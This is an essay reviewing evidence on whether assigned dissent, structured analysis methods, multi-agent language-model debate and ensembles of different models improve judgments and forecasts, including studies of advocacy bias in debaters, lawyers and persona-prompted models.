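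Assigned and sincere dissent may also work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups were less inclined to persist when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Having someone assigned to disagree may make it easier for a real minority to keep speaking up.

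It is hard to say what sincerity would mean for a language model. The closest match to a sincere dissenter may be a sample that reached a different answer without being told to. But in Nemeth's experiment the arguments were the same word for word, and only what the reader believed about their author changed. If the human effect depends on that belief, an experimenter can easily remove the problem by not telling one model that another wrote its objections on instruction. This would not help if assigned authors write worse arguments because they have no stake in them. Nemeth's experiment could not test that possibility because it deliberately kept the arguments identical.

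### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal way to take rival views seriously, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". After the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques work.

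An analyst using ACH draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ranks the one with the least evidence against it first.

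In an example from Mandel's group, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Under this rule B wins by −1 to −2, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B. The group suspects the rule comes from a misuse of Karl Popper's ideas about science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but one contrary report seldom refutes a claim about a particular event, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon.

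In their experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use ACH after a half-day course in it. The others could use any approach they liked. All the analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. From these figures, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, treating the characteristics as independent: 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda. Mandel's group analysed the analysts' probability estimates. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, analysed the written working from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent tests.

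| Measure | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in stated probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and answering with random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33. The ACH analysts became much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. In the other group, the analysts who recognised these best were also more accurate than their colleagues, but this was not true in the ACH group. The method seems to have improved how analysts scrutinised individual pieces of evidence but not the conclusions they drew.

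One reason may be that ACH has no step for base rates, which here are the tribes' shares of the population. Without those shares, the calculation makes the Acanda the most likely tribe, at about 36%, when they are actually the least likely. An analyst who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly could therefore still choose the wrong tribe.

Adjusting and averaging the analysts' probabilities improved accuracy more than the method did. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, the average error across both groups of analysts fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. This supports the averaging view, though the researchers note that averaging random numbers reduced error by a comparable amount, so most of the gain from averaging came from cancelling noise.

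Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's rule of counting only evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Defenders of ACH can therefore object that the experiment tested the method as trained analysts use it, not as Heuer designed it. But the example of hypotheses A and B gives little reason to think that stricter use of the rule would have helped. A better objection for the argument view is that the task supplied every hypothesis and every piece of evidence, so nobody could gain by finding something that the first line of reasoning had missed. Dhami's group argue that a method that fails on such a well-defined problem is unlikely to work on a messier one. Their argument is convincing about how ACH scores evidence, but less convincing about the search for new evidence, which the task did not require.

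Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used more realistic evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti and asked whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible. The evidence came as phrases such as "highly likely" and as reports from informants of varying reliability. Participants first said what probability each phrase or reliability rating meant to them. This let the researchers check whether each person's conclusions followed from their own reading of the evidence, but not whether the conclusions were true. People using ACH were no more consistent than people using no set technique.

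Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people see evidence. In a study by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, stand-in analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH, and their averaged judgments were less accurate afterward. An older experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, did find that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, though not among experienced analysts. These trials give little reason to expect better forecasts from a prompt that has a model fill in an ACH grid. They are less relevant to a prompt that has a second model look for evidence the first one overlooked.

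### From human debate to language models

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed debate between copies of a language model as a way to reduce confident false statements and implausible jumps in reasoning. On six tasks involving reasoning, factual accuracy and question answering, the debating copies did better than one model reasoning step by step or reflecting on its own answer. Their final answers were also less likely to include false facts about which the model was uncertain. On the view that arguing exposes mistakes, this happens because copies that are unsure of a fact give different versions of it, and reading one another's versions reveals the problem. But a vote among separate answers would also filter out facts on which the copies disagree. Later work, including *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), examines when debate improves on such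 a vote.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the copies opposing roles. They argued that once a model reflecting alone becomes confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong, a problem they called "Degeneration-of-Thought". They had one copy answer first, then told a second copy that it disagreed and must give its reasons and its own answer. A third copy acted as judge. After each round, it either accepted a solution or let the debate continue, and if the rounds ran out, it extracted a final answer from the whole exchange.

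One of their test questions is how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early versions of ChatGPT, divided the larger circumference by the smaller and answered 3. When the model reflected on its work, it checked the same formula and confirmed the same answer. In the debate, the second copy objected that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4. (If the small circle has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r, and 8πr divided by 2πr is 4.) The argument view predicts this kind of gain, whereas averaging 3 with another number would not have revealed the missing turn.

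On 200 trick questions, GPT-3.5 answered 26.0% correctly by itself, 27.5% after self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote over several samples and 37.0% with debate. The more capable GPT-4 answered 51.0% correctly without debate.

These results call for caution. Debate beat voting by only 15 questions out of 200. Liang's group give a temperature of 0 for their experiments, and if they used that setting for the vote too, the samples would have been almost identical and the vote a weak baseline. They also chose questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong, so a copy that must reject the first answer is more likely to be right than it would be on ordinary questions. Even on these questions, they found that debate worked best with only moderate opposition.

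The evidence that self-reflection gets stuck on its first answer has a similar problem. In a translation task, debate changed the original answers much more than self-reflection did (49.7 against 19.3 on a measure of difference in wording). But the second debater was told to disagree, so its wording would probably have changed whether or not it had found a better reason. Human raters found errors from misread ambiguity in 24.8% of translations after debate and 29.0% after self-reflection, which is a more useful result and a much smaller difference.

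Since GPT-3.5, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Kim and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought from these models already resembles a debate, which they call a "society of thought". They compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary models built from the same base models, on 8,262 problems. Another AI model labelled the text, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human rater's. At similar lengths, the share of responses that shifted between perspectives was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart. For QwQ-32B the difference was 38 points, and open conflict between perspectives was 29 points more common.

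These comparisons can't show that arguing caused the better answers, because training changed much else about the models. Kim's group therefore intervened in a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then strengthened or weakened this feature while the model solved 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

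Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also asked and answered more questions, changed perspective more often, and checked its results against the target about six more times per problem. This is the strongest causal evidence here that some aspect of an argument's style can improve a model's reasoning.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the disagreement itself helped. Conflict between perspectives rose by about 1.1 instances per problem when the researchers strengthened the feature, and fell by about 1.3 when they weakened it. Yet accuracy rose by 28 points in the first case and fell by only 3, to 23.8%, in the second. If conflict were the main cause, this drop in conflict should have lowered accuracy much more. Checking followed accuracy more closely, rising by about 5.8 instances per problem and falling by only 2.3. The feature may have prompted the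 model to test its result and try again, which works especially well in Countdown because the model can confirm any attempt by doing the sum. A forecaster can't check a prediction this way until the event happens. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, but only by about 4 points more than strengthening randomly chosen features of other kinds.

Kim's group also trained small models with 3 billion parameters on the same game. Before reinforcement learning, some models learned from example solutions written as dialogues between characters, and others from solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of problems, compared with 28% for one trained on monologues. For Llama models, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But a Qwen model given no example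 solutions eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. It also developed more questioning and conflict during training, although the researchers rewarded only correct answers and formatting.

Dialogue training on Countdown also helped models learn faster on a task closer to real-world judgment, telling true political headlines from invented ones. But the comparison models in that test had received no example solutions, so the benefit may have come from worked examples in general rather than from dialogue. None of these experiments tested prompting an already trained reasoning model to oppose its own answer. If training has already taught the model to question itself where that helps, such a prompt may add little, or may make the model keep objecting after it has found the right answer.

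## The view that only independent sources improve a judgment

On the independence view, assigning a model a viewpoint changes what it writes without giving it new information. If a model has wrongly learned that the Doomsday Clock often moves by half a minute, one speaker in a simulated dialogue may use that error to argue for yes, and the other may never challenge it because the same weights generate both speakers. Several answers are still better than one, but on this view only because they cancel random error, which plain resampling also does. The Dutch casino data fit this view, since unlimited guesses from one visitor helped less than one guess each from two people.

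### What disagreement is worth

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied what happens when several neural networks work as a committee. They called the networks' disagreement "ambiguity" and measured it from the outputs alone, without the correct answers. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write out the resulting identity for forecasts. If the outcome is y, the forecasts are p₁ to pₙ and their mean is p̄, then

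(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. This follows from writing each error pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the forecasters. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

The spread can't be negative, so the mean is never worse than its members are on average. But more disagreement isn't always better. In the table below, one forecaster gives 0.30 and the other gives either 0.40 or, after being told to disagree, 0.80.

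| Forecasts | Event happens? | Average error | Spread | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | no | 0.1250 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| 0.30 and 0.80 | no | 0.3650 | 0.0625 | 0.3025 |
| 0.30 and 0.40 | yes | 0.4250 | 0.0025 | 0.4225 |
| 0.30 and 0.80 | yes | 0.2650 | 0.0625 | 0.2025 |

The instruction makes the spread 25 times larger whether or not the event occurs. It also moves the mean from 0.35 to 0.55, which more than doubles the mean's squared error if the event doesn't occur. The move reduces the expected squared error only if the evidence warrants a probability above 0.45, and the size of the disagreement doesn't show whether it does.

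Disagreement that comes from noise always makes the mean forecast less accurate. If someone adds independent random error with variance v to both forecasts, their average error rises by v but their spread rises by only v/2, so the error of the mean rises by v/2. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), which extends the identity to other scoring rules, therefore treats diversity as one side of a trade-off and not as something to maximise. Douven cites critics who say an identity can't show that making a group more diverse will make it more accurate, because nobody can change the spread while holding the other terms fixed. A group gains from a member who is about as accurate as the rest but wrong on different questions. Defenders of the independence view doubt that a role in a prompt can create such a member.

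### Why copies that only count answers gain nothing from talking

Choi and colleagues argue that debate among identical agents does not change their expected accuracy. In their model, each agent has an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer, and answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

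Suppose each urn holds S balls and a share p of them have the colour of the correct answer. On average, N agents give Np correct answers, so the expected share after one round is

(pS + Np)/(S + N) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected next value equals its current value.

Take three agents who are each right 60% of the time, with six correct balls out of ten.

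| Correct answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives exactly 60%. A majority vote before any discussion is right whenever at least two of the three first answers are, which happens 64.8% of the time. A vote after the exchange is right slightly less often, 64.6% of the time, because the same first-round answers, right or wrong, have now influenced all three agents.

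In experiments by Choi's group, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, averaged 77% across seven tasks with a majority vote and 74% after two rounds of debate. A single copy averaged 72%. But voting's lead over debate came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tasks, debate did as well or slightly better, so the theory fits the overall pattern better than it fits each task.

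The 64.8% also depends on the agents being right 60% of the time on every question. If a model is instead right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the rest, it is still right 60% of the time overall. But a vote among three copies is right on 97.2% of the easier questions and 21.6% of the harder ones, or 59.4% overall. Voting among copies reinforces whichever answer the model already favours. On this view, the harder questions need a source that does not favour the same wrong answer.

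The proof assumes that all agents start with the same belief, that everyone reads everyone else's answers, and that agents only count those answers. Rejecting the first assumption does little to defend debate, because Choi's group extends the result to the pooled belief of agents who start with different beliefs. In their experiments, the pattern changed little when each agent read only some of the others' answers.

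According to the argument view, it is wrong to assume that agents only count answers, because a correct answer tends to come with better reasons and a reader should give it more weight. Suppose that in the example above each correct answer adds two balls and each wrong one still adds one. Then each agent's expected accuracy rises from 60% to 64.4%, and a vote after the exchange is right 70.5% of the time, clearly more often than a vote without discussion. Accuracy could rise a lot in practice too. When Choi's group used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, average accuracy rose to about 83%.

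Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove a version of this that doesn't need an answer key. If agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises. Ordinary debate did no better than voting in most of their tests, so they used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence other agents stated. The trained Qwen model beat a majority vote on all eight tests, by between 0.2 and 3.9 percentage points. The voters were apparently untrained copies of the model, so the training may explain some of the gain.

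### Combining forecasts from different models

If the independence view is right, a group should gain most from a member unlike the others, even if that member is not the most accurate. Aitchison and colleagues examined this with 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

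They tried every group of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best group had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The best group without Grok was about 1.7 points worse, although Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini worsened the result by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could easily replace either one.

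The search could use at most three draws per model, so it could not choose five draws from one model, which is the comparison with plain resampling that matters here. Another of their analyses comes closer because it starts from the average of three runs of a single model. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while mixing in the specially trained model gained about 2.7. These amounts are less reliable than the ranking of the models, because the researchers chose the best mixtures on the same questions they used for scoring and gave no confidence intervals.

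Douven instead used a logistic regression, fitted to 160 older questions, to assign a fixed weight to each of 15 models' forecasts. He tested it on 94 questions that were resolved after every model's training data ended. Models whose errors were more independent of the others' tended to receive larger weights (rank correlation 0.48), while a model's own accuracy had almost no relation to its weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast.

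A correlation of 0.48 across only 15 models falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Forecasts using the learned weights had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain average, but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The weighted forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 57% of questions, against 51% for the plain average, a difference of about six questions.

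Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used much more data to test whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They took 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and arranged them in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and paired the weaker ones, forming 1,121 pairs in all. They learned the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

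With learned weights, 28% of pairs matched or beat the strongest forecaster in their group, compared with only 6% with a plain average. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, though someone choosing a pair in advance would not know which one to pick. Larger groups of weaker models did hardly any better than pairs. The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high overall. However, a control test suggests that correcting individual forecasters does not generally explain the gains. Different models seem to have complementary information, but equal weighting, the usual way to combine a forecast with its opposite, often fails to use it.

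### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different developers are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, but also between highly accurate models from different developers.

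Some of this agreement reflects bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of those the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But the paper describes such cases as exceptional, and flawed questions are unlikely to explain agreement as widespread as Kim and Garg's group found.

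More recent models also share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared mistakes and weaker models outvoting the best one probably both contributed to the vote's lower score.

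*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlation among AI judges that choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different developers, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Changing developers therefore added no independence among the leading judges, but including an open-weight judge did. However, the open-weight judges were less accurate on this benchmark, and the most independent groups did not always vote most accurately, which is the trade-off in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity.

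Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group is wrong together, and a vote can't recover the correct answer when no member gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one, far more often than the pairwise correlations predicted.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation. Spiro compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. He concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with noise. This measure exaggerates their similarity because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast on a question. If half of all events happen, two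 forecasters who independently choose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, have errors that correlate at 0.96.

Spiro's bias figures are better evidence of a shared weakness. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so the mean of all three is still 11 points too high.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with groups of similar capability. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, they gave 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. On the still harder Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, but they also gave 1.2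 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered, so diversity on that test mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer.

### The variety inside one model

Critics of the independence view reply that a model is less of a single source than a person is, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another. Its usual answer may draw on only the most common of their viewpoints. If so, a persona could improve the model's judgment just by bringing out knowledge that the usual answer leaves out, as on the averaging view.

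Some evidence suggests that models can give more varied answers than they normally do. Zhu's group drew ten answers to each question and kept five that differed as much as possible. With Qwen, at least one of the five was correct for 91% of questions, compared with 79% for five ordinary samples. But when copies of the model debated the answers, they did not always recognise the correct one. On a broad set of exam questions, debates that began with the varied answers reached 74.3% accuracy, below the 76.4% from a simple vote among ordinary samples.

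Prompts may not recover this variety easily. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompt or the temperature did not fix this, and the loss of variety was worse in models fine-tuned on human feedback. The training data can also contain mistakes that many of its authors share. Across five topics, the biases of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Spiro's three models. Five topics are too few to establish the resemblance, but if models do inherit such biases, viewpoints taken from the same writing may all contain them.

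Choi and colleagues provide evidence for both sides by giving copies of one model different professions. For school mathematics, the roles included a lawyer and an economist as well as a mathematician. The average member's accuracy fell from 87% to 80%, while the accuracy of the group's vote stayed at about 94%, so any benefit from the added variety only offset the weaker members. For medical questions, with roles such as doctor and psychologist, members were about as accurate as before (79%), but the vote's accuracy rose from 79% to 82%, and accuracy after two rounds of debate rose from 81% to 84%. These gains are small and come from one small model, and the roles were professions, not opposing sides. They suggest that a prompt can sometimes make copies err on different questions without making them less accurate, which the strict version of the independence view rules out.

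## The view that taking a side biases whoever takes it

The advocacy-bias view concerns instructions that supply a conclusion to defend, such as "argue that the answer is yes". Its defenders hold that such an instruction changes how the advocate reads the evidence, that the advocate doesn't notice the change, and that it lasts after the argument ends. The doctor and psychologist personas that Choi's group gave to copies of one model had no conclusion to defend.

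The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the theory behind this view in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished reasoning that aims at an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from reasoning that aims at a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, so they search for facts and ways of reasoning that favour it, and accept it if they find enough support. Because this feels to them like ordinary reasoning, good intentions don't prevent it.

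Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people's beliefs led them to argue for a side or arguing for it changed their beliefs. Experimenters can separate these explanations by assigning sides at random. Both groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so a systematic difference that appears later must come from the assignment.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments using material from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. In each pair of participants, one took the role of the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they were reading the same 27 pages. A judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, but participants did not know the amount. Before negotiating a settlement, each participant predicted the judge's award, with a reward for a close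 guess. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report in *Creating Convergence* (1997) that plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted almost twice as much as defendants.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version of the experiment that varied when people learned their role. Half learned it before they read the testimony, and the others learned it only after they had read the testimony and made their predictions. The second group had no side to favour when they made their predictions. They later settled more easily, although by then they had as much to gain from a biased reading as the first group. This suggests that much of the bias enters while people read, and that people who have already formed an unbiased estimate tend to keep it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation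 of information.

Telling participants about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues had more success in an experiment with 98 business students. About half the pairs received a note explaining that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each member then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Without the note, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 65% of pairs settled. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 96% settled.

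Plaintiffs also read in the note that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read that judges often award more than defendants expect, so participants may just have moved their numbers in that direction. But earlier warnings about the bias had not reduced it, so the listing is the more likely cause.

Listing weaknesses removed the lean towards one's own side, but the two predictions still differed. The published standard errors imply that the gap varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about $20,000 without the note and $29,000 with it. With the note, a plaintiff was about as likely to predict a lower amount than the defendant as a higher one. The remaining disagreement looked like random error, which averaging can reduce.

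This remedy resembles the instruction from Lord's group to consider the opposite, which also worked where a request to be unbiased had failed. People became biased when they had to win with a position, and writing down objections to that position reduced the bias. The advocacy-bias view therefore gives less reason to distrust a prompt that asks a model for the weak points in its forecast than one that tells it to defend the opposite forecast.

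### Debaters, law students and lawyers

People who regularly argue for assigned sides might learn to keep their beliefs separate from their arguments. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so their opinion of their own skill did not affect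 the answer. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning money.

After those 15 minutes, the two sides were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on which side would win. An hour of hearing the other side did not close either gap. The gap on the facts went from 7.2 to 5.1 points. The gap in confidence about which side would win went from 6.9 to 7.9 points at the two online tournaments, the only ones that measured it again after the debate. Neither change was statistically significant. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had not simply ignored their opponents. Language models that debate one another also tend to finish more confident than they began.

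The shift lasted at least until the next day. In a final survey at the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, although debaters had argued about at least one other motion in between. Nobody surveyed them after that. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found in bargaining experiments that the bias was weaker after negotiation than before. So there is good evidence that the bias outlasts the exercise by a day, but little that it lasts longer.

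Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference to the bias. The more experienced debaters showed a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the others, but were just as biased about which side would win. The competitions' adjudicators expected the bias and overestimated it on the facts, so it persists among people who know about it.

The debaters' bias was about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect, which includes a weak effect on donations to charity, was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may have favoured large effects and that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the Texas lawsuit experiment and found results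 largely in line with the original, but the effects were only about half as large, which also points to some exaggeration.

Part of the bias comes from the arguments people collect. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann's group estimates that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the bias in confidence but only 14% of the bias in factual beliefs.

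Assigning people a side can also change their beliefs before they have argued for it. *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. In the first, participants read a story about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for fraud, that stated whether he was guilty. They then played his prosecutor or defence attorney in a game that required no weighing of evidence. The defence "disproved" evidence by pressing the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" from the screen, and the prosecution did the same with "INNOCENT". Another experiment compared people who were going to play the prosecutor with people who only had to learn the prosecutor's rules, to separate the effect of having the goal from the effect of merely thinking about it.

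Melnikoff and Strohminger found that an incentive to advocate was enough on its own to change people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias also appeared when the experimenters paid people to form true beliefs, and among practising lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. They conclude that the effect is automatic and that advocates can't control it. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, also found that law students favoured their own side when predicting the outcome of a legal argument, within 40 minutes of being randomly assigned to it. Reminding the students that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy didn't reduce the bias.

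### What a side costs in accuracy

A bias can be easy to detect and still do little harm to a forecast. The debating experiment allows a rough estimate of the harm, because a debater's chance of winning the prize was 1 minus the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability. The online adjudicators, who had no side, answered the same factual questions and had an average chance of 69.3%, or a Brier score of 0.307. Debaters scored 0.344 with the small prize and 0.347 with the large one. All three groups would have done better by answering 50% each time, which scores 0.25.

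Schwardmann and colleagues attribute the difference in Brier score between debaters and adjudicators to self-persuasion, but most of it probably has another cause. Suppose that taking a side moves a forecast by d, up for one side and down for the other. A random draw decides the side, so the move is as likely to help as to hurt on any question, and the expected Brier score rises by only d². The two sides were 7.8 points apart online, so each had moved by about 3.9 points, which adds about 0.0015 to the score, or about 4% of the difference. To explain all of it, advocacy would have had to move every forecast by about 19 points. Advocacy would explain more if forecasts moved much more for some people or questions than for others, but adjudicators may also have known more.

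Opposite biases also tend to cancel. The two sides' average answers on the facts were 51.5% and 60.5%. Their midpoint, 56.0%, was close to the 54.6% average of the adjudicators, who were uncommitted. When the biases are equal and opposite, averaging the two sides is as good as averaging two plain samples with the same random error. It can be better only if arguing also brings out something new.

So for a forecaster who collects numbers from both sides, the human evidence is less worrying than the phrase "automatic bias" suggests. It is more worrying when one person argues one side and then decides alone, or when arguing shifts the two sides' numbers by different amounts. The effect on debaters also varied a lot between motions. Their bias on the facts was more than three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

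### Models with and without personas

A language model has no salary or reputation to protect, but it learned from the writing of people who do. The early evidence of distorted reasoning in models came from personas unrelated to the task. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta and colleagues found that asking a model to answer as a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning tasks by 33% on average, compared with answering as an able-bodied person. This shows that a persona can bring stereotypes into a model's reasoning, but it is not evidence of motivated reasoning, because the persona had no stake in the answers.

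Dash, Reymond and colleagues tested directly for motivated reasoning in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025). They gave eight models political and demographic personas and had them do two tasks from human experiments, telling true headlines from false ones and interpreting numerical results from scientific studies. Personas made the models up to 9% worse at the headline task. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. Both figures are the largest effects found. Prompts designed to remove the bias were mostly ineffective, much like the reminders to law students.

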